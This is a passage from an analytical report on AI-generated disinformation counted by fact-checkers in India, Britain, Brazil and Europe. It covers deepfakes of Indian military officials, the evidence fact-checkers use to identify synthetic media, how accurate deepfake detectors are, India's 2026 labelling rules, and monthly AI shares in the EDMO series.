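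The subjects followed the news closely. Hours after an Indian Tejas fighter crashed at the Dubai Air Show on 21 November, a fake clip showed the head of the air force criticising the government for adopting the aircraft. Another showed the army chief, Upendra Dwivedi, promising to cut the number of non-Hindu soldiers by more than half. One account posted four deepfakes to claim that the activist Sonam Wangchuk had died in custody. Raina thought officers had become easier to imitate because they spoke in public much more after Operation Sindoor. The unit came to expect a manipulated version of every statement by a service chief.

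This is good evidence that the same accounts kept spreading similar fakes and that some of those accounts hid their locations, but it is weaker evidence of a single organisation. Rebelo and colleagues describe synchronised activity but do not publish posting times or a map of which accounts shared whose posts. Supporters of one side in a conflict often copy each other without instructions. In several places, Rebelo and colleagues treat a coordinated campaign as established, but they also write that the activity "bears signatures" of an influence operation and that it is not clear who is behind it.

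The location evidence is also more mixed than BOOM's summary suggests, and a location label doesn't identify who runs an account. NewsMeter, another Indian fact-checker, lists 13 accounts in *Pakistan-linked social media handles target Indian institutions with warfare propaganda in 2025* and also concludes that they were coordinated. But it gives Pakistan as the location of only five. Three are listed in the United States, although NewsMeter saw signs of a link to Pakistan in each. Another three are listed in "South Asia" and one in India, and one location is unknown. Three of BOOM's four main sources are among the 13, none with Pakistan as its location. The Quint found that @InsiderWB's location was hidden, though Pakistani accounts regularly picked up its posts.

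Indian officials go further than the fact-checkers in attributing fakes to Pakistan. Deshpande (2026), in *Operation Fake News*, reports the government's position that most fakes about the armed forces come from Pakistan. IANS's *Delhi Police warns of Pakistani social media campaign fuelling misinformation* (2026) quotes a senior officer as saying that intelligence teams had identified more than 400 Pakistani accounts, many of them active during Operation Sindoor. Neither report includes the underlying evidence, and the Indian government is a party to the dispute.

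BOOM's figures for the campaign differ. Rebelo and colleagues mention "more than 30" fact-checks on synthetic media since Pahalgam. They must mean the campaign alone, because BOOM had published about that many AI fact-checks of all kinds by the end of June. Chowdhury counts 45 for the full year. Either BOOM added up to 14 more in December, which would be a rapid pace, or Chowdhury applied the label to a wider set of clips.

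### The Digital Rights Foundation study

A Pakistani study offers a partial test. In *Conflict in the Age of Algorithms*, Khan, Khan and colleagues examined disinformation about the same conflict for the Digital Rights Foundation (DRF), a Pakistani non-profit, which published the study in August 2026. Between May and December 2025, they collected public posts from X, Facebook, Instagram, YouTube, TikTok and Bluesky. They coded the posts by hand into categories such as manipulated media, hate speech, casualty claims and AI-generated content, and compared the volume of posts with the timing of military events.

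The sample contains about 1,100 posts from April and May that the team classed as disinformation, malinformation (true information used to cause harm), hate speech, gendered disinformation or generative AI content. Most came from Indian accounts, but the balance depends on where the researchers looked, so this doesn't establish that India produced more falsehood than Pakistan. The Indian data came from the Center for the Study of Organized Hate (CSOH), a research group. For its own report on the conflict, *Inside the Misinformation and Disinformation War* (2025), CSOH used the work of fact-checkers, including BOOM, to decide which narratives to look for. If the data it gave DRF came from the same exercise, the two sources are not fully independent.

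Khan and colleagues had a code for AI-generated content but give no percentage for it. They describe it only in words, for example that Pakistani content on YouTube "largely consisted" of AI-generated clips. A percentage would have been hard to interpret because the team counted generative AI content as a reason to include a post, so the sample would contain more of it than an ordinary selection of posts about the war. They also state that they did not set out to measure how common disinformation was.

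They ask readers to treat their findings on coordination as indicative, not conclusive, because public data rarely reveals who directs an account. The one network they map links hashtags that appear together on YouTube videos. They take its density as a sign of deliberate messaging, which seems too strong to me, because almost any news report on the conflict would tag New Delhi, Islamabad and Kashmir together.

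The study also covers largely different material. Its main sample is from April and May, but many of the deepfakes BOOM describes appeared between July and November. Khan and colleagues found that every X post they had documented from the conflict was still online when they published. The suspected network BOOM describes often deleted its posts, and X suspended or blocked several of the accounts. The DRF sample therefore probably contains few of that network's posts, and the study neither confirms nor refutes BOOM's claim.

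Much of the synthetic material from the conflict in the study has nothing to do with fake admissions by officials. Pakistani accounts posted sexualised AI images of an Indian woman pilot whom Pakistan had supposedly captured, a story that officials on both sides denied. Indian accounts posted AI videos of Pakistani politicians begging for water and of Modi as a hero. Mainstream Indian news outlets were also a major source of false stories, such as the claim that Karachi's port had been destroyed.

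Deepfakes targeted officials on both sides too. BOOM's category of 45 covers only Indian targets, but a fake video showed Pakistan's army spokesman, General Ahmed Sharif Chaudhry, admitting the loss of two jets. DRF's founder, Nighat Dad, told the ABC in a report carried by RNZ (2025), New Zealand's public broadcaster, that only the dialect and some typically Indian mispronunciations of Urdu revealed that it was fake. Raina heard Urdu in the fakes of Indian generals. Both clues are consistent with a forger from the opposing country, but neither identifies a government.

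### Old footage and the same main target

About four in five of BOOM's fact-checks in 2025 were not about AI-generated content. Even in May, during the fighting between India and Pakistan, 64.4% of all its fact-checks dealt with old or unrelated material, about five times as many as dealt with AI. The ruling Bharatiya Janata Party (BJP) shared a montage of supposed Indian strikes on Pakistan that showed Iranian missiles hitting an Israeli airbase, according to BOOM. Several news channels presented October 2023 footage of Gaza as an Indian attack. A video said to show damage at Pakistan's Nur Khan airbase came from Khartoum airport in Sudan. A warning that a Pakistani cyberattack would shut India's cash machines had been circulating in various forms since 2017.

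Muslims remained the most frequent target of false claims for the fifth year in a row, with 97 fact-checks in 2025. The number fell from 183 in 2023 to 172 in 2024, then by 44% in 2025, and its share of all fact-checks fell from 15.4% to 13.3% to 9.1%. Part of the drop may come from a change in labelling. For 2024, BOOM counted claims that targeted the community, whereas Chowdhury counts articles under the topic "Islamophobia", which could be narrower. Chowdhury also lists 46 fact-checks on Bangladesh separately, and some of those dealt with claims that falsely accused Muslims of attacking Hindus.

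The examples Chowdhury gives under that topic use an older method, misrepresenting what a video shows. People passed off a video of a man torturing his wife as a crime by a Muslim, and a video from Mexico as the murder of a Hindu girl in Murshidabad, West Bengal. Chowdhury doesn't report how many of the 97 involved AI.

This leaves little support for Chowdhury's conclusion in the annual report that the new technology mainly serves older narratives against "religious minorities and democratic processes". Some AI cases do fit, such as the supposed terrorist at the Kumbh, the fake promise to remove non-Hindu soldiers and the Bihar deepfakes. But the largest AI groups with published counts are slop and fakes of officials, politicians and journalists. Unless a great many of the 96 unlabelled cases targeted minorities or elections, most of BOOM's AI cases were about something else.

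### Deepfakes of officials in 2026

Fact-checkers have continued to find deepfakes of Indian officials in 2026. In April, BOOM debunked new ones of Chauhan and Brigadier Neeraj Khajuria. In the original video, Khajuria had only described how the army stopped enemy drones. The Quint found that someone had altered Chauhan's retirement speech so that he seemed to say his superiors had asked him to resign.

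The forgers adapted quickly when officeholders changed. Dwivedi retired as army chief on 30 June 2026. Two days later Jaisanker (2026), in *Videos of Indian Army Chiefs Criticising Withholding Of Op Sindoor Deaths*, debunked clips of both Dwivedi and the new chief, General Dhiraj Seth. AI voiceovers made both men appear to accuse the government of concealing deaths in Operation Sindoor, which was still a subject of fakes more than a year after the conflict.

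The most recent example, from the first week of December, is a deepfake of India's National Security Advisor, Ajit Doval, complaining that the United States never offered India a place on a trip to a space station. It appears in The Quint's *WebQoof Recap* (2026), a list of the week's most viral falsehoods. No published evidence connects the clip to the accounts BOOM investigated. The same list includes a video of the opposition politician Rahul Gandhi arriving at an airport in October, which people presented as a protest against M. K. Stalin, a former chief minister of Tamil Nadu. It also includes a September 2025 clip of a local councillor taking down a picture of the state's current chief minister, which people shared as new.

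## How a clip is shown to be AI-generated

Fact-checkers have several ways to test whether a clip is synthetic, and each proves something different. BOOM has not published a breakdown of the evidence behind its 219 AI verdicts, but there is one for the British fact-checking charity Full Fact. In *AI-Generated Disinformation in the UK*, Cunliffe-Jones, O'Leary and colleagues (2026) examined 112 articles that Full Fact published between January 2025 and March 2026, all of which raised the possibility that AI had played a role.

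| Type of evidence | Fact-checks (of 112) |
|---|---|
| Glitches in the picture or sound | 68 |
| Details that conflict with verified facts or footage | 63 |
| No credible corroboration | 60 |
| Resemblance to earlier fakes | 47 |
| Watermarks or written disclaimers | 36 |
| Statement from the subject or another interested party | 32 |
| Expert analysis | 19 |
| Track record of the account | 18 |
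| Admission by the account | 11 |

The numbers add up to 354, so the average article used about three types of evidence.

### Original footage and visible flaws

Many AI fakes start from a genuine recording. If a reverse image search finds that recording, a fact-checker can play the two versions side by side and note where they differ, as BOOM did with General Chauhan's speech. This proves that someone altered the clip, which is enough for a verdict of "false". Counting the clip as AI-generated requires further evidence, because a human mimic could have recorded the new words.

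Finding nothing in the search is only weak evidence that the whole clip is synthetic, since the source video may be private or missed by search engines. Fact-checkers can also ask whether the event would have left other traces. When people shared an image of a satellite supposedly brought down by an Iranian missile, Full Fact noted that nobody had reported such an attack and that companies and governments would probably have detected the debris. This is a good reason to think the event never happened, but it doesn't establish how someone made the picture.

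Glitches are more direct evidence of AI. Full Fact checked an image of Iranian soldiers escorting American servicemen from a crashed bomber, in which one of the soldiers had three hands. This is strong evidence, because cameras don't add hands and a human editor would have no reason to. In a fake news report about Prince William, the newsreader paused in unnatural places. This is weaker evidence, since a clumsy edit can also cause odd pauses.

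Conflicting details also help. In fake images of Venezuela's president, Nicolás Maduro, in American custody, Maduro wore different clothes than in verified pictures.

Glitches are still the evidence Full Fact uses most often, but Cunliffe-Jones and colleagues write that checkers find them less often than they did three years ago. A clip without visible flaws may still be synthetic. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), people often do no better than chance at identifying deepfakes, and in one study they mistook voice clones for the real speaker 80% of the time.

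### Detection software

A detector is a classifier, a program that sorts files into "real" and "AI-generated". Developers train it on many labelled examples of both, and it learns statistical traces that people may not notice. It then gives each new file a score and classifies the file by comparing that score with a threshold. BOOM reported detector scores above 80% for the pictures of Shah Rukh Khan at the Maha Kumbh. A score of 80% means an 80% chance that a picture is AI-generated only if the developer has calibrated the tool on similar pictures.

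Detectors are useful when there is no original and no obvious flaw. But they give little explanation for a verdict, and they can fail on the output of a generator that was missing from their training data. *Media Integrity and Authentication* (2026) recommends them as a last resort for material that watermarking and similar systems have missed. However, they are the main defence against material from people who deliberately use open-source or custom-built models.

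### Watermarks and provenance metadata

Some AI tools mark their output with a visible logo or an invisible signal such as SynthID, which Google introduced in 2023 and embeds in the image or video. Google lets some fact-checkers use its more advanced detection tools. Cunliffe-Jones and colleagues regard watermarks as the strongest evidence of artificial origin. Half of the 36 cases in the table involved Google's watermarks, and in 13 of those the mark was invisible without SynthID. In another eight cases, the only mark was a written disclaimer or a user's name.

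A positive SynthID result is good evidence that someone created or altered the file with a particular company's tools. It doesn't show how much they altered, so a retouched real photo could carry the watermark too. A negative result proves very little, because many generators don't add this watermark. Coverage is growing, though, and OpenAI started a similar programme in 2026.

Provenance metadata is a record that travels with a file. The main standard comes from the Coalition for Content Provenance and Authenticity (C2PA), whose "Content Credentials" can show where and when someone took a photograph and how they edited it, including with AI. They can therefore support a finding that a picture is genuine, which an AI watermark can't do. But the record is easy to lose. A screenshot, for example, normally doesn't keep it.

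### Expert help

Indian fact-checkers can send difficult cases to the Deepfakes Analysis Unit, which the World Economic Forum (2024) describes as a resource set up under the Misinformation Combat Alliance, an Indian coalition against false information. Members of the public can also forward audio notes and videos to the unit's WhatsApp number and receive an assessment of whether the recordings contain AI-generated elements, according to Meta's *MCA’s WhatsApp Helpline* (2024).

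The unit combines detection tools with human analysis, so its opinion is not fully independent of the software. Experts can add context and compare results from several tools, but they can't always reach a conclusion. The human rights organisation WITNESS runs a similar service for journalists and fact-checkers around the world. According to its *New Global Benchmark Sets Standard for Truly Effective AI Detection*, 36% of the service's cases produced no reliable result, for reasons such as poor media quality or unrepresentative training data.

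### The alleged call between Swati Maliwal and Dhruv Rathee

Audio without pictures is the hardest material to judge. Full Fact's experts often can't reach a firm conclusion about it, and the voice may be a skilled impersonator's. BOOM faced this problem in May 2024.

Swati Maliwal, a member of parliament from the Aam Aadmi Party, told police that an aide to Delhi's chief minister, Arvind Kejriwal, attacked her at Kejriwal's residence. The aide denied it. The YouTuber Dhruv Rathee then made a video alleging that the complaint was false. Soon afterwards, users of X and Facebook shared what they said was a recorded phone call between Maliwal and Rathee. In it, Maliwal seemed to describe being beaten in front of Kejriwal and his wife, ask Rathee not to make a video about it, and discuss with him whether his "payments" were arriving on time.

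Chowdhury (2024), in *Viral Phone Call Between Swati Maliwal And Dhruv Rathee Is A Deepfake*, first listened for flaws and, nine seconds in, heard an abrupt cut and Maliwal's voice overlapping with itself. Chowdhury then ran the recording through Itisaar, a detector from the Indian Institute of Technology in Jodhpur, which classified it as a deepfake with very high confidence. BOOM also sent it to researchers at Contrails, a deepfake detection company, who found "clear patterns of AI voice cloning" in both speakers. BOOM rated the claim false.

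None of these steps is conclusive. A bad edit of a genuine call could also make a voice overlap with itself. The article gives no error rate for either tool, including on phone-quality audio, and includes no comment from Maliwal or Rathee.

Other fact-checkers agreed with BOOM. The Quint reported signs of cloning in both voices and suggested that the forger had either converted one person's speech into another's voice or generated the speech from text. Adhikari (2024) relied on experts for the same verdict in *‘AI-generated, fake’*. But The Quint's assessment is worded much like the one Contrails gave BOOM, so it may also come from Contrails, in which case the verdicts of BOOM and The Quint are not independent.

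The number of tools matters less than whether they make the same mistakes. For example, a tool that flagged 80% of cloned calls and 10% of genuine ones would be eight times as likely to flag a clone as a genuine call. Two such tools would be 64 times as likely to both flag a clone, but only if their errors were independent. If developers trained both on similar recordings, the second flag may add very little evidence. BOOM's verdict on the call is probably right, but the published evidence is weaker than it would be with an original recording for comparison.

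### Accuracy on media that people actually shared

Some companies advertise accuracy above 98%. Lin, Lin and colleagues (2025), in *Fit for Purpose?*, tested such claims on 232 images and 173 videos from a database of political deepfakes and disputed media that people had posted on social media. They ran the commercial tools in September 2025. These are some of the results:

| Tool | Image accuracy | Fake images missed | Video accuracy | Fake videos missed |
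|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reality Defender | 93.5% | 5.5% | not tested | not tested |
| AI or Not | 89.2% | 12.0% | 75.1% | 17.0% |
| ChatGPT (GPT-5) | 84.6% | 18.0% | 68.8% | 36.9% |
| Hive Moderation | 83.6% | 18.5% | 44.5% | 66.0% |
| Calling everything fake | 86.2% | 0% | 81.5% | 0% |

The crude rule in the last row does so well because most of the sample was fake. None of the commercial detectors beat the rule on video.

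Both false alarms and misses matter for a count like BOOM's. Lin and colleagues don't list false alarms separately, but their published rates imply that the sample had about 32 real images and 32 real videos. On that basis, AI or Not and Hive each wrongly flagged only one real image. On video, AI or Not flagged 19 of the 32 real clips, while Hive flagged three but missed 93 of 141 fakes. The paper at one point describes Hive's 66% as a tendency to call real videos fake, but the figures are consistent only if 66% is the share of fakes it missed. With so few real items, these false-alarm rates are very rough.

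Several tools were better at ranking files than at classifying them. Researchers measure ranking with the AUC, the probability that a tool gives a randomly chosen fake a higher score than a randomly chosen real item. Random guessing gives an AUC of 50%. GPT-5 reached 96.6% on images and 85.3% on videos, so a better threshold would have improved its accuracy. But a fact-checker with one clip and no files already known to be real or fake can't easily find that threshold.

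Results are similar on a larger collection, Deepfake-Eval-2024, which has 1,950 images from social media, 1,191 of them fake. *Revisiting Simple Baselines for In-The-Wild Deepfake Detection* (2025) reports an accuracy of 82% for the best commercial tool and 81% for a simple classifier built on a standard vision model. Labelling every image fake would have scored 61%. The collection also includes other media, and *Continuously Evolving Deepfake Detection* (2026) reports that no commercial system reached 90%, while open-source detectors lost roughly half their AUC compared with earlier tests. Guessing gives an AUC of 50%, so losing half leaves even an excellent detector close to chance.

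Much of BOOM's material is harder still, because it is speech in Indian languages. The *IndieFake Dataset* (2025) contains about 27 hours of genuine and fake speech by Indian speakers, collected because earlier data lacked such voices. The most impressive result comes from a developer's test of its own detector, which caught all but 17 of 741,594 synthetic clips in Hindi, Tamil, Bengali and Telugu, according to *Neural Defend ARCAS 290M* (2026). But researchers had generated the clips with known tools, and the test included no real speech, so a program that called every recording fake would have scored 100%.

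Older detectors did much worse on samples of the same synthetic speech mixed with real recordings. Their equal error rates ranged from 8% to 93%, compared with 50% for guessing. The equal error rate is a detector's error rate at the threshold where misses and false alarms are equally common.

Compression is another problem, since many of the clips BOOM checks have passed through WhatsApp, which uses the Opus format for voice notes. Audio detectors often rely on traces above 8 kHz, which Opus discards, according to *A Survey of Threats Against Voice Authentication and Anti-Spoofing Systems* (2025). *Measuring the Robustness of Audio Deepfake Detection under Real-World Corruption* (2025) reports limited detection performance even with high-quality Opus files, which sound fine to a listener.

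The one test on pictures that had passed through WhatsApp is in *SDiFL* (2025), which compares programs that locate the edited part of an image. All of them got worse after compression by social networks. The images were edited rather than AI-generated, so the test is only indirect evidence about AI-generated clips. *Evaluating Deepfake Detectors in the Wild* (Pirogov and Artemev, 2025) likewise found that ordinary JPEG compression can significantly reduce performance on deepfake images made in a laboratory.

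Developers can partly correct for this. *Bridging the Gap* (2025) trained detectors on videos compressed to imitate what social networks do, and these detectors did about as well as ones trained on videos that had really been shared. When Lin and colleagues compressed or blurred their political deepfakes further, most results barely changed, presumably because the platforms had already degraded the files.

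None of these tests measures accuracy on Indian-language clips taken from WhatsApp, so the error rate for the material BOOM handles most is unknown.

### How certain the verdicts are

BOOM's annual count treats each article as either about AI-generated content or not, but the evidence is often less clear-cut. None of the 112 Full Fact articles gave a numerical level of certainty, so Cunliffe-Jones and colleagues classified the wording. Of these articles, 33 stated unequivocally that AI was involved, and 13 said "almost certainly" or something close to it. The other 66 called AI "very likely", "likely" or "possible", or did not assess how likely it was.

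Only 46 of the 112 verdicts, or 41%, were therefore close to certain. The others may still be right. A fact-checker can be sure that a politician never announced a policy and still not know how someone made the video.

The count depends heavily on how certain a fact-checker must be before counting a case as AI-generated. Full Fact's AI share for the period was 24% including suspected cases, but it would be about 10% counting only the 46 firmest cases. That gap is larger than most plausible detector errors would produce. BOOM calls its 219 cases "AI-generated", which suggests a stricter rule than Full Fact's, but it doesn't break them down by certainty.

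Published verdicts also make the methods seem to work more often than they do. Full Fact drops some inconclusive investigations, so its articles over-represent cases it could settle.

### How errors change the share

Two rates determine how far errors distort an AI share. Sensitivity is the proportion of AI items that a fact-checker correctly identifies as AI. Specificity is the proportion of non-AI items that the fact-checker correctly identifies as not AI. Then:

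observed share = sensitivity × true share + (1 − specificity) × (1 − true share)

The sum is the AI items that the fact-checker catches plus the non-AI items it mislabels as AI.

In an example with invented numbers, a newsroom has a sensitivity of 80% and a specificity of 95%. In the first year, 5% of the items it checks are AI-generated. It catches 80% of those, which adds 4 percentage points to the observed share, and mislabels 5% of the other items, which adds 4.75 points. The observed share is 8.75%, and more than half of the AI verdicts are wrong. In the second year, the true share is 20%. Correct AI verdicts now add 16 points and false alarms add 4, so the observed share is also 20%. It matches the true share because the misses and false alarms cancel out. The newsroom would report that the share had slightly more than doubled, when it had quadrupled.

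A detector with low specificity overstates the AI-generated share most when AI items are rare. *Measuring Generative AI Content in Political Campaigns* (2026) cites a false positive rate of 6.5% and a false negative rate of 1.6% for an OpenAI model that labelled images on X during the 2024 US election. If those rates applied to a collection in which 5% of images were AI-generated, the model would label about 11% as AI-generated.

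Researchers who know both rates can reverse the formula to estimate the true share. *The uneven rise of AI-generated web content* (2026) describes such a correction for web text from 2019 to 2026. It estimates false alarms partly from web pages dating from before 2022, when AI-written pages were rare. BOOM could run a similar test on old videos, but it would have to test its whole process, including the search for originals, not just the software.

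### Whether better detection could explain BOOM's rise

The AI share of BOOM's fact-checks might have risen because BOOM got better at recognising AI, even if AI items were just as common among the claims it checked in 2024 as in 2025. The formula limits how much of the rise this could explain.

If BOOM never mislabelled a non-AI item as AI, the second part of the formula is zero and the observed share is sensitivity times the true share. If the true share was also the same in both years, BOOM's sensitivity in 2024 must have been 0.41 times its sensitivity in 2025 (8.37% divided by 20.52%). Sensitivity can't exceed 100%, so BOOM would have caught at most about 41% of AI items in 2024. If it caught only 80% in 2025, it would have caught 33% in 2024.

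This would mean that at least 265 of the 1,291 fact-checks of 2024 involved AI, and that BOOM recognised 108 and missed at least 157. Most of the misses could not be among the 526 fact-checks of old and outdated claims, because BOOM had usually found the earlier material for those. Excluding these and the 108 recognised cases leaves 657 articles, and BOOM would have had to overlook AI in about one in four of them. This seems unlikely, especially since fakes from 2024 tended to have more visible flaws.

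BOOM may instead have dropped suspicious clips that it couldn't prove were synthetic. Those clips would be missing from both the total and the AI count, so the calculation has to use the odds, which rose by a factor of 2.83. At the limit, BOOM would have published only 1/2.83, or about 35%, of the AI cases it looked into in 2024, and dropped nearly 200. This is easier to believe than 157 misclassified articles, because nobody outside BOOM sees the cases it drops, but it is still a lot of dropped cases for a newsroom that published about 25 articles a week.

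Better detection alone also fits the timing poorly. Most of the rise came after June 2025, so BOOM's sensitivity would have had to more than double around the middle of the year. A gradual improvement wouldn't do that, though a powerful new tool might. SynthID is the obvious candidate, but in Full Fact's sample it revealed an otherwise invisible watermark in only 13 of 112 cases, or 12%. If BOOM had needed SynthID for the same proportion of its 219 cases, doing without it would have lowered the 2025 share only to about 18%.

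More false alarms are an even less likely explanation for the rise. If the true share had stayed at 8.4% and BOOM had caught every AI item in both years, about 130 of the 219 AI verdicts in 2025 would have to be wrong. Better detection probably contributed to the rise, but it is very unlikely to explain all of it.

### India's labelling rules

Since 20 February 2026, Indian law has required platforms to label realistic synthetic media. The Ministry of Electronics and Information Technology introduced the requirement on 10 February in notification G.S.R. 120(E), which amended its 2021 rules for online intermediaries. On 26 February, the ministry's *Corrigenda* (2026) corrected a reference to criminal law in the notification.

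The rules apply to "synthetically generated information". Vikaspedia's *Information Technology (Intermediary Guidelines and Digital Media Ethics Code) Amendment Rules, 2026*, a guide on a government information portal, gives the definition in rule 2(1)(wa) as audio and visual material "artificially or algorithmically created, generated, modified or altered using a computer resource". The material must also appear authentic and depict a person or event in a way that people are likely to find indistinguishable from the real thing. Bar and Bench (2026) lists exclusions for routine editing, translation and training material.

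This definition differs from BOOM's category. It doesn't require AI, so it could include a convincing fake made in ordinary editing software. It leaves out text, and some AI slop may be too surreal to qualify. A label would therefore be useful evidence that a clip is synthetic, but not proof that BOOM should count it as AI-generated.

The main duties fall on two groups:

- Under rule 3(3), services that allow people to make synthetic media must label it and attach metadata or another identifier. Business Today (2026) reports that the metadata must be permanent and that platforms may not allow anyone to remove the labels. According to Bar and Bench, the metadata requirement applies only where it is technically feasible.
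- Under rule 4(1A), large social media platforms must ask users, before publication, whether their content is synthetic. They must check the answer with reasonable technical measures, such as automated tools, and display a prominent label if either the user or the check confirms that it is.

Platforms must also remove unlawful content faster, within three hours of a court order or a reasoned notice from an authorised official, and within two hours of a complaint about nudity or impersonation.

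Labels could raise or lower BOOM's AI count. They would make some cases easier to prove, so BOOM might publish articles it would once have dropped. They could also bring lightly altered photos into the count if platforms label them as synthetic. But a clearly labelled clip should fool fewer people, which gives BOOM less reason to check it, and fast removal could stop some fakes before they spread.

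The rules will probably work least well on the people BOOM most wants to catch. A forger can answer the platform's question falsely, use an open-source model that adds no watermark, or crop out a visible label. The platform must then rely on detectors, which have the weaknesses described above and may also lead it to label genuine footage. It is hard to see how a platform could check private WhatsApp messages without breaking their encryption. People can also miss an intact label, as with the small "spoof" notice on the Manoj Bajpayee video.

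Most of 2026 falls under the new rules, so BOOM's next annual figure won't be strictly comparable with the 20.5%. Counting how many verdicts relied on a platform label, a watermark or a detector would let readers estimate how much of any change came from the rules.

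## Counts by other fact-checkers

Other fact-checkers also published far more articles about AI-generated content in 2025 than in 2024, so BOOM's rise is less likely to have come only from a change in its own newsroom. Each organisation defines and chooses its cases differently, so these increases don't show that AI content was equally common in every country.

AI cases were rare before 2023. In AMMeBa, a 2024 study of images in published fact-checks, Dufour and colleagues found that AI-generated images were negligible until early 2023 and then increased quickly. Cunliffe-Jones and colleagues write that Full Fact published its first AI fact-check in early 2023 and that other fact-checkers started at a similar time. They see a picture of Pope Francis in a puffer jacket, which went viral that year, as the tipping point, because most earlier AI images had been fantastical rather than realistic.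 BOOM's 97 AI fact-checks of 2023 therefore date from the first year in which fact-checkers had many AI cases to count.

### Lupa in Brazil

Lupa, a Brazilian fact-checking agency, had a steeper rise than BOOM. It recorded 39 AI cases in 2024, or 4.6% of its fact-checks, and 159 in 2025, or 25%, according to Agência Brasil's *AI-created fake content in Brazil more than triples from 2024 to 2025* (2026). The headline understates the change, since a 308% increase means the number of cases slightly more than quadrupled.

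Agência Brasil doesn't give Lupa's totals, but the percentages give estimates of them. Dividing 39 by 0.046 gives about 850 fact-checks in 2024, and dividing 159 by 0.25 gives about 640 in 2025. Rounding makes little difference, since a 2025 share between 24.5% and 25.5% would put that year's total between about 620 and 650.

Lupa's total therefore fell by about a quarter, compared with 17% at BOOM. Its non-AI fact-checks fell by about 41%, from roughly 810 to 480. If that number had stayed at 810, the 159 AI cases would have made up 16% of the total. On the log scale used for BOOM's figures, about 73% of the rise in Lupa's AI share comes from more AI fact-checks and 27% from fewer others, close to BOOM's split of 68% and 32%. The election calendar may have contributed here too, since Brazil held municipal elections in 2024 and no regular elections in 2025.

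Lupa describes the change as structural. In 2024, forgers mainly used AI for scams, such as deepfakes of celebrities advertising fraudulent websites. In 2025, almost 45% of the AI cases had an ideological slant, up from 33%. Ideological cases rose from about 13 to about 70, but the other cases also more than tripled, from about 26 to nearly 90. The rise in ideological cases therefore accounts for only about half of the 120 extra cases.

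WhatsApp's share of the misinformation Lupa examined fell from almost 90% in 2024 to 46% in 2025, while the short-video apps Kwai and TikTok became more important. Lupa thinks fakes now spread over more platforms, but its staff may also have searched more platforms. Fact-checkers who spend more time on short-video apps will probably find more AI video.

### Full Fact in Britain

Cunliffe-Jones and colleagues report that confirmed or suspected AI claims made up 24% of Full Fact's fact-checks from January 2025 to March 2026. They add that the same study a year earlier would have found 8%. If that means exactly a year earlier, the two periods overlap by three months (January to March 2025), so the difference between non-overlapping years is probably a little larger.

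The 112 articles in their study can't be the whole 24%, because Full Fact would then have published only about 467 fact-checks in those 15 months. Full Fact's *Annual Review 2025* (2026) gives a total of over 643 for 2025 alone. At that rate, Full Fact would have published about 800 in 15 months, so 24% would be roughly 190 articles, and the 112 would be only 14%.

How the researchers collected the articles probably explains the gap. Full Fact had no complete system of tags for AI cases, so the researchers searched its website for words such as "AI" and "artificial". They then added some articles that Full Fact's internal records listed as potentially AI-related but whose published text never mentioned AI. The 24% probably comes from the internal records, in which case the study left out about 80 cases. The 24% could instead refer to a narrower set of about 467 articles, but Cunliffe-Jones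 and colleagues describe it as a share of all fact-checks published.

The estimate that near-certain cases made up about 10% of Full Fact's output depends on the missing 80 or so cases having the same mix of strong and weak verdicts as the 112. If none of the missing cases was near-certain, the total would be 46, or about 6% of 800.

Full Fact's monthly figures suggest that most of the growth came late in 2025. *Five lessons from our fact checking in 2025* (2025) reports that Full Fact staff suspected AI in four fact-checks published in November 2024 and in at least 27 published in October 2025. Full Fact averaged about 54 fact-checks a month in 2025, so 27 would be half of an average month's total. But Full Fact presents the comparison as anecdotal, and may have chosen October because its count was striking.

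Of Full Fact's 112 articles on AI cases, 30 concerned invented government announcements of new fines or charges for public services, or of new limits on personal freedom, such as a cap on how many flights people may take in a year. Many of the videos making these claims had similar formatting, backgrounds and voiceovers, which Cunliffe-Jones and colleagues take as a sign of a common creator or tool. A few prolific video-makers could therefore noticeably raise a national fact-checker's AI share.

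Full Fact admitted in its annual review that it had not expected the rise. In early 2025, it had predicted that AI would be "a relatively small part of the misinformation picture", based on the claims it had corrected in 2024. It therefore had no special reason to look for AI, so eagerness to find it is a poor explanation for the start of the rise. Staff may still have become more alert to AI as the year went on.

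### The European monthly series

The European Digital Media Observatory (EDMO), an EU-funded network, publishes the most detailed series. Every month it sends a questionnaire to its fact-checking members in the EU and Norway. It had 55 such members when it described the process to the EESC, an EU advisory body, and between 32 and 38 answered in each month discussed here.

The chart in EDMO's *After Ceuta, disinformation fuels racism and religious intolerance* (2026) shows the AI share of European fact-checks since March 2023. EDMO's *AI-generated disinformation hits a new record in October as information integrity crumbles* (2025) reported a record 12% for October 2025. Three more records followed, in EDMO's *Pro-Russian and xenophobic disinformation are relying more and more on generative-AI* (2025), *AI-generated disinformation is on the rise* (2026) and *Crises in the USA, Venezuela, Greenland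 and Iran fuel disinformation in Europe* (2026). By January 2026, one in five European fact-checks was about AI content.

The share then dropped to 17% in February, according to EDMO's *Disinformation uses the Olympics to spread anti-Ukrainian false news* (2026), and rose again in March. EDMO's *Orbán's fall sends shockwaves in disinformation's European ecosystem* (2026) gives 14% for April, down six percentage points, which puts March at about 20%. (The brief says "compared to April", evidently a slip for March.) EDMO's *Disinformation about the US–Israel war on Iran* (2026) counts 1,690 fact-checks in March, so about 340 of them concerned AI. Cesarini's *Old conspiracies and new technologies* (2026) also describes a sharp rise in AI-generated manipulation that month.

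The share fell to 11% in May, according to EDMO's *Hantavirus disinformation rekindles COVID and vaccines conspiracy theories* (2026), and returned to 15% in June, according to EDMO's *FIFA World Cup 2026* (2026). It fell again in August and returned to 15% in September.

| Month | Organisations | All fact-checks | AI fact-checks | AI share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| October 2025 | 32 | 1,722 | 210 | 12.2% |
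| November 2025 | 32 | 1,486 | 205 | 13.8% |
| December 2025 | 38 | 1,605 | 252 | 15.7% |
| January 2026 | 34 | 1,633 | 325 | 19.9% |
| February 2026 | 32 | 1,253 | 211 | 16.8% |
| March 2026 | 34 | 1,690 | about 340 | about 20% |
| April 2026 | 34 | 1,644 | 236 | 14.4% |
| May 2026 | 32 | 1,558 | 175 | 11.2% |
| June 2026 | 32 | 1,361 | 210 | 15.4% |
| September 2026 | 35 | 1,525 | 235 | 15.4% |

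The AI share has shown no upward trend since January 2026, so the rise seems to have levelled off, at least for now. The share averaged 13.9% in the last quarter of 2025, about 19% in the first quarter of 2026 and 13.6% in the second. September's share, 15.4%, was still higher than in any month before December 2025, so European fact-checkers were dealing with more AI content than a year earlier.

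EDMO predicted in its October 2025 brief that the share would keep rising, which it did for only a few months. Full Fact's forecast for 2025 was wrong in the opposite direction. Both organisations had extrapolated from what they were seeing at the time.

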